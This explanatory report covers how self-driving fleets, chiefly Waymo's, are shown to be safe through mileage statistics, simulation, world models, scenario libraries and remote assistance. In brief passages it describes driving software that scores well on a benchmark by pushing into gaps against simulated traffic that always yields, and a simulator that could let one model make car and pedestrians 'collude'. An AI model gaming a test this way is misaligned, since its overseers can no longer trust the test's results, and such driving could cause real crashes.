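# Simulation testing and remote human assistance as safety assurance for self-driving fleets

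## Why road testing alone cannot show that a driverless fleet is safe

A driverless fleet is a group of cars that carry passengers through ordinary traffic with nobody at the wheel. A company has to decide whether the cars are safe enough before it sends them out, and again whenever it changes their software. Counting crashes on the road is a poor way to measure the risk of fatal ones, because traffic deaths are so rare per mile that even a company with a large fleet needs more than a year of driving to estimate the fleet's death rate reliably. Companies therefore also use simulation to test new software on a computer before it drives a real car, and remote assistance, in which staff at a distance help a car when its software cannot determine what to do.

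Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the clear leader in the United States and has published the most about its methods. In November 2026 it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The service had reached 15 markets by December, and earlier in the year Waymo had reported more than 500,000 paid rides per week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays TechCrunch. The cars add about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), and Waymo itself puts the pace at over 4 million miles a week.

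*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from state regulator data, that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California were driven without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026. The fleet may also grow quickly. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report based on unnamed sources and cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026).

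### What "driverless" means

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineers' association. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) quotes and adopts SAE's definitions.

The dynamic driving task is the real-time work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it. It includes slowing for a child on a bicycle, but not choosing the destination.

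An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while engaged. In a robotaxi, it includes the cameras, radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), on-board computer, and software that makes driving decisions, such as when to brake for a bicycle.

SAE's levels of automation classify these systems by what they need from people. A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but may ask a human to take over, so someone behind the wheel can read email in a traffic jam but must be ready to drive. A level 4 car also drives itself only in certain conditions, but within them it needs no human fallback, so its passenger can sleep in the back seat. A level 5 car would be able to drive anywhere a person can. The fleets discussed here are level 4. Waymo uses "driverless" for trips on which it expects no human, in the car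 or working remotely, to take on any part of the driving task.

A self-driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of places, speeds, weather conditions and times of day in which it is designed to drive. Companies and regulators can narrow this domain as well as widen it. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and that Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country. Its cars continued to operate on other roads.

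A level 4 car also has to cope when it cannot continue driving. It should then come to a stable, stopped state, called its minimal risk condition. A human driver with a burst tyre does the same by rolling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights. "Minimal" is relative, since a car stopped in a live lane is still in danger.

### The arithmetic of rare events

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, calculated how many test miles would be enough to show that self-driving cars are safe. At the time, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had logged about 1.3 million miles of automated driving. The study's benchmark for human drivers was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

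Start with the easiest case, a fleet that has never had a fatal crash. Let r be the death rate that the fleet has to beat, per mile. At that rate the chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − r)ⁿ. Now choose n so that this chance is only 5%. A fleet with a death rate of r or worse would complete n miles without a death at most one time in twenty, so if a real fleet does complete them, we can claim with 95% confidence that its rate is below r. Solving for n gives:

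n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

The 3 appears because ln(0.05) is about −3, while the denominator is nearly −r when r is tiny. With r at 1.09 per 100 million, n is about 275 million miles. Human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, which is roughly the expected number needed before zero deaths would be meaningful evidence.

Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A fleet that covers 4 million miles a week needs about 69 weeks. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, so at its present pace it would have passed 275 million in the first days of July.

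The matter is not yet settled, partly because the calculation assumes no deaths, and at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of one and fell into the road, where another car struck him and drove off, according to the incident report summarised in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The description does not suggest that the Waymo car caused the crash, but the human benchmark counts deaths regardless of blame, so a like-for-like comparison has to include this one. With one death, the same reasoning requires about 4.7/r miles, or 435 million.

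The benchmark is also a poor fit. The figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country, including motorcycles and heavy trucks. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo's comparison with human drivers uses only city streets. Kalra and Paddock meant their numbers for cars that can drive everywhere, and noted that a more limited system needs a different benchmark. The benchmark also shifts as human driving changes. In 1994, the American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

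Showing that a fleet is probably no worse than human drivers is the least demanding standard. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to measure a failure rate to within 20%, and to show that a fleet is 20% better than human drivers with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The table gives their results and how long each distance would take to drive at 4 million miles a week.

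| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million (69 weeks) | 3.9 million (1 week) | 1.6 million (3 days) |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion (42 years) | 125 million (31 weeks) | 51 million (13 weeks) |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion (over 50 years) | 161 million (40 weeks) | 65 million (16 weeks) |

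Measuring the rate of any event to within 20% requires observing it about 96 times. If a fleet were as safe as human drivers, almost a hundred people would therefore die over the billions of miles in the left-hand column before its death rate was known this precisely. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes more miles the smaller the difference is. If they were only 5% better, it would take 215 billion miles.

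The argument is weaker now for the other two columns, injuries and crashes. In 2016, the hypothetical 100-car fleet would have needed 5.7 years to measure an injury rate to within 20%. Waymo now drives that far in about seven months. A large fleet can therefore measure its injury and crash rates, and the dispute is now about how to compare them fairly with those of human drivers. But Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, Clubic reports.

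Even sufficient mileage is available too late to inform the decision to release a fleet. It comes from cars already on public streets, most of which carry members of the public for part of the day, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could demonstrate before release. Waymo likewise describes its mileage data as "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness through its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

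### Why new software reopens the question

The formula treats r as a fixed property of one system, but Waymo kept changing its software, its cars and the cities it drove in over the years in which it drove its 271 million miles. Strictly, the 69-week period starts again with every release.

Some of the evidence gathered before a software update still applies afterwards. A release that adjusts how the car reads a flagger's hand signals, for example, leaves most of its other behaviour unchanged. But a mileage total cannot show how much of the earlier evidence carries over. Updates also do not always work as intended. Late in 2025 Waymo sent out an update to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations now under investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator,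 happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher who reworked the RAND problem with colleagues objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. He argues that every developer takes precautions that justify some confidence in a car in advance, so the realistic question is how much safe driving adds to that confidence. He thinks test miles can show more than the RAND calculation implies, but he still finds strong claims hard to prove, and the conclusions depend heavily on how much confidence was justified before testing.

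Suppose that a new release is equally likely, as far as anyone can tell, to have a tenth of the human death rate or three times that rate. If the fleet then drives 4 million miles in a week and nobody dies, the probability that the release is the safe one rises only from 50% to about 53%. A whole year without a death would make it almost certain that the release is the safe one, provided that the software stayed the same all year. But a bad release would do its harm in the first weeks, before anyone noticed, and during those weeks nearly all the confidence in a release has to come from evidence gathered before the cars went out.

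### The loop that companies use instead

Kalra and Paddock named several possible sources of evidence of safety, including simulation, tests of set scenarios and limited pilot programmes, but warned that some uncertainty would remain even with these methods. Companies have since combined them into a cycle.

Simulation testing begins with recorded drives. Engineers turn stretches of the cars' sensor logs into scenarios, which are traffic situations with set positions, speeds and actions of road users that can be run again as tests. If a Waymo car once records a cyclist swerving around an opening car door, engineers can test later releases on the same situation. They can also alter the recording. In February 2026 Waymo presented a simulator that can change the route, the weather, the time of day or the behaviour of other road users in a recorded drive. It can also generate scenes that the fleet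 has never met, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The company claims billions of simulated miles, compared with nearly 200 million real miles at the time of the presentation.

Engineers then test each release on the scenarios before it drives on its own. Webb and colleagues describe two kinds of test. Scenario tests check whether the software handles particular situations as Waymo requires. In simulated deployments, engineers replay a large volume of recorded driving with the new software to see how it would have behaved overall, which comes closer to the fleet-wide rates that RAND wanted to measure. Work on closed tracks and public roads continues alongside, and the results of each kind of testing inform the others. When Waymo enters a new area, people first drive the cars by hand, then the ADS drives with a trained operator aboard, and later it drives without one. By September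 2020, Waymo had completed only 74,000 miles without an operator aboard, a distance that the present fleet covers in about three hours.

The cars on the road have help from remote staff. Most companies say these staff answer requests from the cars and do not watch each one, so the common term "remote monitoring" is loose. Waymo states in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff do "not continuously monitor" vehicles. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote staff on duty at a time for 3,000 cars.

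Problems on the road inform the next round of tests. According to Webb and colleagues, Waymo's field safety programme collects possible problems from the cars' driving after a release and from employees, riders, suppliers and the public. Waymo can then change the software, narrow the operating domain, or both.

Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 followed this pattern more than once. In May Waymo paused freeway driving, saying it needed to fix how its cars behaved around construction sites. Hubbard records that it resumed at the end of July. The fix did not satisfy California, which imposed its ban in November. That month Waymo also recalled the fleet's software over a problem with closed freeway lanes and said it was still working on a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events, so a count of crashes would have missed the problem. To test a remedy without sending cars back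 into construction sites, engineers need a simulator in which the old software makes the same mistake it made on the road.

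## How a driving simulator works

A driving simulator runs a self-driving car's own software in a virtual world. It calculates what the car's sensors would detect, passes this to the driving software, and moves the simulated car according to the software's commands. It repeats these steps every fraction of a second of simulated time until the scene ends. Another program then scores the drive.

### One simulated drive, step by step

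Suppose a car has driven past a row of traffic cones into a closed freeway lane, and engineers want to try new software in the same situation. They need a starting scene: a map of the road, the state of any traffic lights, and the position, speed and heading of everything that moves. They can take the scene from the log of the real drive, stage it on a test track, or invent it.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo creates simulated emergencies in which another road user does something surprising. Most often, trained staff acted out the conflict on a closed track while an instrumented car recorded it. Mannequins replaced pedestrians where the scene was too hazardous for people. Engineers could then change the positions or speeds of the other vehicles in the recording to turn a harmless encounter into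 an emergency. Some scenes, such as high-speed conflicts or encounters with light rail, could not reasonably be staged, so Waymo created them entirely in software.

The simulator then gives the driving software either sensor data, meaning camera images, lidar points and radar signals, or object tracks, a ready-made list of the objects around the car and how each one is moving. Tracks take much less computing, but the part of the software that recognises objects never runs when they are used.

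Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026 because some of them might enter closed freeway construction zones, according to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese opinion column. Either the cars failed to recognise the closed zone, or they wrongly prioritised avoiding some other hazard. The column classes the first as a perception fault and the second as a planning fault, although they look the same from outside. If the simulator supplies a list with every cone correctly labelled, engineers can reproduce the planning fault but not the perception fault, so Kusano and colleagues use real or simulated sensor data, including its noise. They note that some earlier methods ignored perception or reduced it to a correction factor.

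Waymo's simulator runs the same perception, prediction and planning software as its cars. Because a real car cannot stop or turn instantly, a mathematical model of the vehicle calculates how it would respond to the software's commands. The simulator also moves the other road users and calculates what the sensors would detect from the car's new position. Engineers call this a closed loop, because what the car does in one moment changes what it senses in the next. *Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a Waymo system for simulating road users, gives each one a new action every 0.2 seconds, so a ten-second scene takes 50 rounds.

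Scoring depends on the purpose of the test. In Waymo's collision avoidance tests, a program records whether the car touched anyone and estimates the probability of a serious injury from the impact. The collision count excludes impacts to the rear of the car and any that occur while it is stationary. The tests also leave out crashes that the car's evasive manoeuvre might cause with vehicles outside the original conflict. Kusano and colleagues explain that estimating this risk would require predicting what other drivers do, which is a hard problem for simulators generally.

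Waymo also has a more general scoring system, the Critic, an AI model that looks for bad driving in simulation and on the road. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that the Critic's checks include safety, traffic law, and how comfortable the braking feels, and that without a good Critic the driving software risks "grading its own homework". That is a fair reason to separate the two systems, but Waymo built both, so a good score from the Critic is still the company's own assessment.

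### Why Waymo slows its software down

Kusano and colleagues use software-in-the-loop testing, which runs the real driving software on ordinary computers instead of the one in the car. This lets Waymo run a very large number of scenes in parallel, but it also creates a timing problem.

Simulated time does not have to pass at the same speed as real time. The simulator can wait for the software to finish its calculations before it produces the next sensor readings. Without a correction for this wait, the simulated car would react faster than a real one. At 45 miles per hour a car travels two metres in a tenth of a second, which can determine whether it collides with something or narrowly misses it.

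Waymo measures how long each software module takes to run on its cars in the field and uses the 95th percentile of those times in simulation. The module finishes within that time in 95 out of 100 runs. Using the average would be too lenient, because a car that usually reacts quickly may still be slow when a child runs into the road.

Setting each module's simulated delay at the 95th percentile is pessimistic if modules slow down independently. Three modules in a row would then all be this slow only once in 8,000 times, so the simulated car would nearly always react later than the real one. But if a crowded junction slows every module at once, the delays are about right for the scenes that matter most. In either case, a fixed delay does not represent the slowest 5% of a module's runs.

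Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the simulator to physical parts of the car, such as its computer, and vehicle-in-the-loop testing uses the whole car. Both reproduce computing and network delays more accurately than software alone. Waymo uses them to check that its hardware meets requirements, but not for collision avoidance testing, which must be finished within several weeks of choosing a candidate release. Kusano and colleagues argue that real hardware would add a lot of cost and time without making the simulated sensor data more realistic.

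Running the same software twice on the same scene can also give slightly different results, because messages between modules may arrive in a different order. Waymo repeated its whole evaluation about ten times to measure the effect. In 95% of comparisons, the scores for groups of similar scenes changed by no more than 1.5% for collisions and 0.6% for serious injuries. This shows the test is repeatable, but a simulator can also be wrong in the same way every time. Waymo repeats some scenes on a track to check whether the simulator's results match real driving.

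### The fault in log replay

The easiest way to add traffic to a simulated road is to replay a log recorded by the fleet. Every other road user does exactly what it did in the recording, even if the car running the new software acts differently. *MixSim* (2023) reported that the industry largely relied on this kind of replay.

Replaying a recording causes problems when the new software makes a different decision from the old. For example, the recorded car might have been travelling at 12 metres per second (27 miles per hour) with another car 15 metres behind it at the same speed. In simulation, the new software brakes gently for a cyclist, at 3 metres per second squared. Almost any real driver behind would slow down, but the replayed car does not, because nobody braked in the recording. The gap shrinks by 1.5t² metres after t seconds, so the replayed car hits the simulated one from behind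 after about 3.2 seconds.

The difference in position, heading, speed and acceleration between the recorded and the simulated car is called pose divergence, or simulation drift. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), which set up a public benchmark for simulated road users, warns that replayed road users seem far more aggressive than real people because they never deviate from their paths. Leaving rear impacts out of the collision count, as Waymo does, would remove the false alarm in this example, but not one caused by a replayed car turning across the front of the simulated one.

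Replay can also hide a real danger. Suppose a van began to pull out in the original drive, then stopped because the recorded car sounded its horn. In the replay, the van stops even if the new software never sounds the horn. The simulated drive ends without a collision and looks like a success, although a real van might well have kept going.

The sensor data has a similar problem. Cameras and lidar recorded the scene from one path, and a car that moves a lane to the left would have a different view. It might see a pedestrian whom a parked truck hid from the recorded car.

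Logs are still useful for some tests. Engineers can check whether new perception software detects the cones by running it on the recorded images, since nothing has to react in that test. Replay is also reasonable as long as the new software drives much like the old. It is least reliable for testing a change in driving behaviour, which is often the reason for running a simulation. Waymo now calls replay alone "insufficient" and compares it to stepping into a video in which the traffic doesn't respond to what you do.

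### Road users that react

A simple remedy is to give other vehicles a rule for keeping their distance. Waymax, a simulator that Waymo offers to researchers, can do this with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following other cars. Each vehicle stays on its recorded path but speeds up or slows down according to the traffic around it. In the example above, the car behind would then brake.

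The formula makes simulated traffic yield too readily. *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025), a study of the driving benchmark nuPlan, found that vehicles that use it do not detect cars in adjacent lanes. They ignore a car that is trying to merge, then brake too hard if it does. Software can therefore score well by pushing into gaps, because the simulated traffic always gives way. Driving this way on a real freeway could cause a crash.

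Waymo's researchers have instead trained simulated road users to imitate real ones. The most direct method is behavioural cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict what a recorded person did next. It works poorly in a closed loop because a small error takes a simulated driver off the course a person would have followed. The network has fewer examples to learn from there, so the next error tends to be bigger. Igl and colleagues found that road users trained with existing imitation methods often collided with each other or drove off the road.

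Symphony runs 16 versions of a scene side by side. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish simulated behaviour from recorded behaviour and scores the simulated road users at every step. Every two seconds, the program discards the eight least realistic versions and copies the remaining eight. This removes most of the implausible driving by the end of the scene.

The researchers found that this made the road users far more realistic but also too much alike, because the selection repeatedly favoured behaviour that was easy to simulate. They therefore give every simulated driver a route before the scene begins, with the routes chosen to match the mix in real traffic. All 16 versions use the same routes, so a driver assigned a left turn at a junction turns left in every version, even if going straight would be easier to simulate.

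Simulated drivers need to vary because dangerous behaviour is usually uncommon. Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021) gives the example of a tailgater at an intersection. In a randomly chosen case, the tailgater would probably brake in time, but Waymo also has to test what happens when that driver is distracted and doesn't. A simulator with only average drivers could be very realistic in most scenes and still miss this case.

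Researchers compare newer models on Waymo's public benchmark. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the task. A model receives a map and about a second of recorded movement, and must produce 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. The benchmark then measures how probable the real outcome was according to those 32 versions. This is a sensible measure because it penalises a model that always predicts the same thing. But eight seconds is short, and a model can score well on ordinary traffic and still simulate rare emergencies poorly.

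*RLFTSim* (2026) uses a realism score as the reward in training. The model trains in a closed loop and learns from the results of its own mistakes, which behavioural cloning does not allow. A familiar risk in machine learning is that a model trained on a score may improve only in the respects that the score measures.

### From ten seconds to a whole trip

Learned models have trouble with longer drives. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) compared them with SUMO, a traffic simulator that uses hand-written rules. The learned models were more realistic over short periods, while SUMO was more stable over long ones and followed traffic rules more consistently. The study suggests combining the two approaches.

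Most simulations of logged events last less than ten seconds, according to *SceneDiffuser++* (Tan, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Waymo researchers. If engineers let such a scene run longer, the recorded cars drive away and no new ones arrive. If the car being tested leaves the recorded route, it soon reaches an empty street, where it can hardly fail a test because the log contains no traffic and no record of whether the lights were red or green.

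SceneDiffuser++ generates the missing traffic and lights as the car drives. It is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data, in this case the movements of road users and the states of traffic lights. It also predicts whether each of them is present and visible at every moment, so a pedestrian can step out from behind a bus, or a car can leave the scene, without a special rule. The researchers trained the model on 9.1-second clips but ran it on much larger maps, extending a kilometre around the recorded drive.

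They also identified a subtler fault in its predecessor, SceneDiffuser. One model had controlled both the self-driving car and everyone around it, which they say could lead to "collusion". A pedestrian and a car moved by the same model may avoid each other more neatly than strangers would. A fair test needs road users that react to the car without knowing its plans.

Trip-length simulation could help with events that take longer to unfold, such as an encounter with an ambulance. Tan and colleagues also hope to use it to estimate, before a release, how often problems would occur on the road. SceneDiffuser++ is still a research system. The paper measures how closely its traffic resembles recorded traffic, which is only part of what such an estimate would require.

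### Generating what the sensors detect

SceneDiffuser++ produces positions and movements. To test perception as well, a simulator has to turn these into images and lidar points.

A driving simulator can produce camera images by reconstructing a recorded scene in three dimensions. *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End to End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that keeps separate models of the background and of each vehicle, places the vehicles where the simulation requires them, and draws the scene from the simulated car's current camera position. If the car moves a metre to the left, the view changes to match. But a reconstruction can only contain what the original sensors captured, so the simulator can draw little or nothing when the simulated car turns into a side street that the original car drove past.

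Conventional sensor simulation does not need a recording. Kusano and colleagues used it for scenes that Waymo could not stage, and tried to recreate the range, field of view and noise of the real sensors.

A more recent approach uses a world model, an AI model that predicts how an environment will change and how actions will affect it. It generates new sensor data from what it learned in training, so it can continue a drive beyond the recorded route. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) trained driving software in two simulators, one that shifted the viewpoint of real footage and one that generated footage with a world model. The software learned to drive in both. However, the scenes a world model generates may be less accurate. If the simulated car turns into a side street off the recorded route, the model will produce a plausible street, but not necessarily the real one.

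### The Waymo World Model

Waymo's simulators show how the field has moved from replaying drives to generating them. Nextgov's *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes Carcraft, a program created by the engineer James Stout. 9to5Google's *Waymo details ‘Carcraft’ simulation software, ‘Castle’ testing site for self-driving car training* reports that Carcraft began as a way to play back recorded drives and grew into a tool for running large numbers of simulations. In 2021 Waymo introduced SimulationCity, which could create whole journeys, from a 20-minute ride across San Francisco to an 11-hour truck run from Phoenix to Dallas. It could also simulate raindrops on the sensors and the glare of a low sun, and place a car in a city that Waymo had mapped but never driven in autonomously. In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which can put an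 elephant in the road.

Waymo built its simulator on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, which, like Waymo, is part of Alphabet. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo argues that this gives its simulator an advantage over those that learn only from a company's own driving, because it can generate things from those videos that no Waymo car has encountered.

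A Waymo car relies on lidar as well as cameras, so the company trained the model further to produce both camera images and lidar data in the format of Waymo's sensors. The two have to agree, because if the images showed an elephant 20 metres ahead and the lidar data put it at 30, the software would receive conflicting data that a real elephant would not produce.

Engineers can control the model in three ways:

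- They can change what the car does in a recorded drive, for example to find out whether it could safely have continued where it originally gave way.
- They can change the layout of the scene, including the road, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users. For a closed freeway lane, they could in principle vary the layout of the closure and run the same software on each version.
- They can describe in words what should change, such as the weather, or ask for a whole new scene.

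Layout control seems the most useful of these for a repeatable safety test because the engineers decide where everything is. With a written description, the model fills in the details, so someone has to work out what it generated before judging how the car should have responded.

The model can also turn ordinary dashcam or phone video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed in the same place. Waymo's examples include drives in Norway and Death Valley. The company says this gives the greatest realism because the simulation starts from actual footage. That is reasonable for what the camera recorded, but an ordinary camera does not measure distance and a dashcam usually faces one direction, so the model has to infer the lidar data and whatever was to the sides and behind.

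Long scenes are harder to simulate because they take more computing and their quality tends to deteriorate. Waymo says it has a more efficient version of the model that can simulate longer scenes at large scale, and it showed clips of a car driving through a busy neighbourhood and around a stopped vehicle on a freeway. It gave no figures for how long the scenes are or how much computing the new version saves.

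The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with the announcement. The evidence for the model's realism is a set of clips that Waymo selected. The clips show that the model can produce convincing pictures of a tornado, but they cannot show whether Waymo's software would react to a real tornado as it does to the simulated one.

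DeepMind's own models illustrate some of the difficulties. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a successor to Genie 3 in October 2026, with more advanced physics and more natural human movement. Objects in Genie 4 may still change position or appearance during long sessions or after complex edits, according to the Japanese news report *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (マイナビニュース, 2026). Google still lists complex physical interactions and legible text among the unsolved problems. Both matter in a driving simulator, which has to simulate collisions and show readable road signs. Waymo's version of Genie 3, adapted for driving, may have fewer of these faults, but Waymo has not published the measurements that would show whether it does.

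### Other companies' simulators

Nvidia, which supplies chips and AI models to developers of self-driving cars, has built a world model called OmniDreams for closed-loop testing. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) criticizes reconstruction, as Waymo does, for depending too much on the original recording and coping badly with new or fast-changing scenes. OmniDreams generates sensor data in real time, and the driving software's actions affect what it generates next. Nvidia has demonstrated it with its own driving model, Alpamayo 1, and with a person at a steering wheel. Nvidia's technical paper gives outside researchers more to examine than Waymo's blog post does.

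Most of what is known about Tesla's approach comes from second-hand reports and from an October 2025 talk at a computer vision conference by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president for AI, recorded in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). TeslaMagz, a site that covers the company, reports that Tesla can turn footage from a car's eight cameras into a three-dimensional scene that engineers can drive through. The site says they can add fog, a running pedestrian or a sudden lane change, and can replay a moment when the software made a mistake to see how a retrained version handles it. The freeway example requires this kind of replay. Tesla's cars do not use lidar, so its simulator does not need to generate lidar data that matches the images.

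In China, Baidu launched Apollo World in November 2026 to help train its Apollo Go robotaxis. Like Waymo's model, it generates camera and lidar data. Baidu says the system can produce up to 100,000 kilometres of simulated driving a day, according to a news-agency report in Mint, *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. The British company Wayve has also announced a world model that generates synthetic driving data.

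These companies have therefore converged on much the same idea, but their public descriptions are not enough to rank their simulators. A fair comparison would run the same driving software on the same events in each simulator and check the results against what happened on the road. Their announcements contain demonstrations and totals instead.

### What a billion simulated miles means

The most common of these totals is the number of simulated miles. Waymo spoke of "billions" in February 2026 and of "tens of billions" in August. Carcraft had already covered 2.5 billion miles in 2016, according to Electronic Design, which cites a report in *The Atlantic*. The fleet drove a little over 3 million real miles that year. If simulated miles counted like real ones, Google would have had ample evidence of its cars' safety a decade ago, including for fatal crashes.

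Simulated miles cannot be counted like real ones, partly because engineers choose them. Carcraft concentrated on "interesting" miles, since uneventful driving teaches engineers little. This is a good way to find faults, but it means that dividing simulated crashes by simulated miles does not give a real-world crash rate. Kusano and colleagues state that they do not weight their scenes by how often each would occur on the road, and that they do not aim to estimate an overall crash rate.

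Distance is a poor measure of testing. A ten-second emergency at 30 miles per hour covers about 0.08 miles, so a company that tested 100,000 different emergencies of that length would report only about 8,300 miles. It would still learn much more than it would from simulating a million miles of empty freeway. Repeating one short scene with tiny variations would also add miles, but after a while the extra runs would reveal almost nothing new.

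Simulators differ in how much computing they do per mile, so daily mileage is a poor measure of their quality. Apollo World generates detailed camera and lidar data, while a simulator that only moves objects around on a map can cover the same distance with far less computing. Carcraft drove 8 million miles a day in 2017. Baidu's 2026 claim for Apollo World comes to about 62,000 miles a day, less than a hundredth as much.

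Companies use simulated miles to train software as well as to test it, and software may do well on a scene simply because it was trained on that scene. The miles relevant to a release decision are those that the same release drove in scenes left out of its training. A company's total across many years and software versions does not separate these out.

Someone assessing a simulation programme would therefore learn more by asking about particular events. After Waymo's cars failed to stop for school buses in Austin and a power outage disrupted its service in San Francisco, a reporter asked whether the company had simulated such situations. TTNews' *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that a company spokeswoman declined to comment but said that the World Model "can simulate virtually any scene".

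## Scenario libraries and the model human driver

A simulator can create almost any scene, but engineers must decide which scenes to run and how well the car must do in them. Waymo's most detailed published method for deciding both is Collision Avoidance Testing, which Kusano and colleagues described in 2022. Each test is an emergency in which one road user, the initiator, does something surprising and another, the responder, has to react. The Waymo car is always the responder.

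Waymo keeps a library of these scenes. Before it starts driverless service in a new area, it runs the candidate software through the library and compares the results with those of a mathematical model of an attentive human driver in the same scenes. The software passes if it does at least as well as the model. The test leaves out sensor failures and other faults in the car, which Waymo examines separately. The ride service that Kusano and colleagues tested did not yet use freeways, and they expected the method to keep changing.

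### Where the scenes come from

Waymo's engineers begin with a vocabulary for describing traffic conflicts. It lists the kinds of road user, where each starts and ends, what manoeuvre each makes, and what signs, signals and lanes the road has. Combining the entries produces a very long list of possible encounters, many of which the engineers can discard. For example, two cars that approach each other and both turn right do not conflict, and a service that avoids unprotected left turns does not need to test them. The engineers then note anything that might make the remaining encounters harder, such as a low sun, a steep hill or a parked truck that hides a pedestrian.

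Engineers then check the list against records of human crashes. National databases, including NHTSA's record of fatal crashes, can reveal a type of crash they forgot. But most of these records come from police reports or later investigations, so they contain little about how everyone was moving in the last few seconds before the crash. They also undercount some kinds of crash.

Naturalistic driving studies fill part of this gap. Volunteers drive cars fitted with cameras and sensors for months, and the recordings include real crashes and near misses. The largest public study of this kind, SHRP 2, followed more than 3,000 American drivers. Waymo uses such recordings, together with dashcam footage and its own cars' logs, to give the other road users in its scenes realistic speeds and accelerations.

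All of these sources except Waymo's own logs describe trouble human drivers got into. Software may struggle with something people handle easily, so Waymo also looks for scenarios in its test drives. When a trained operator takes over from the software, engineers simulate what would have happened otherwise. If the simulation ends in a collision that someone else started, the engineers check whether the library already has a similar scene and add one if not.

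### From a description to a test

ISO 34502, an international standard published in 2022, sets out a framework for this kind of testing. A developer identifies situations that could be dangerous, turns them into tests, and uses the results to judge whether the system is free of unreasonable risk. The standard's three levels of detail come from PEGASUS, a German research project.

A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a child runs into the road from between stopped cars". A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, such as a car speed of 10 to 25 miles per hour and a distance to the child of 5 to 20 metres. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each quantity, say 17 miles per hour and 8 metres. Engineers can run only concrete scenarios, and they can run the same one again on the next release.

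The number of concrete scenarios in a single logical one grows rapidly with the number of quantities that vary, a problem engineers call the parameter explosion. If six quantities matter in the scenario with the child and the stopped cars, and engineers try ten values of each, they have a million versions to run. At ten seconds each, these would take 116 days of simulated time. A seventh quantity would raise that to more than three years. Kusano and colleagues estimate that testing every possible appearance of the objects in their scenes could by itself make the library hundreds or thousands of times larger.

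ISO 34502 suggests segmentation as a solution, and Waymo uses it. Engineers divide the possible scenes into groups that should behave alike and test a few representatives of each. Suppose a car pulls out of a driveway in front of the Waymo car, which is in the nearest lane. The engineers vary whether parked cars hide the driveway and whether the next lane is free to swerve into, because both matter. Whether the road has three lanes or five in that direction hardly matters.

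Segmentation depends on the engineers' judgement of what matters. It works if the software responds to similar scenes in similar ways, but software that learned from examples may detect a pedestrian in a red coat and miss one in a patterned coat. Waymo therefore tests perception separately on many kinds of object. It also reran the whole San Francisco and Phoenix test in simulated light fog, because its cars would drive there in those conditions.

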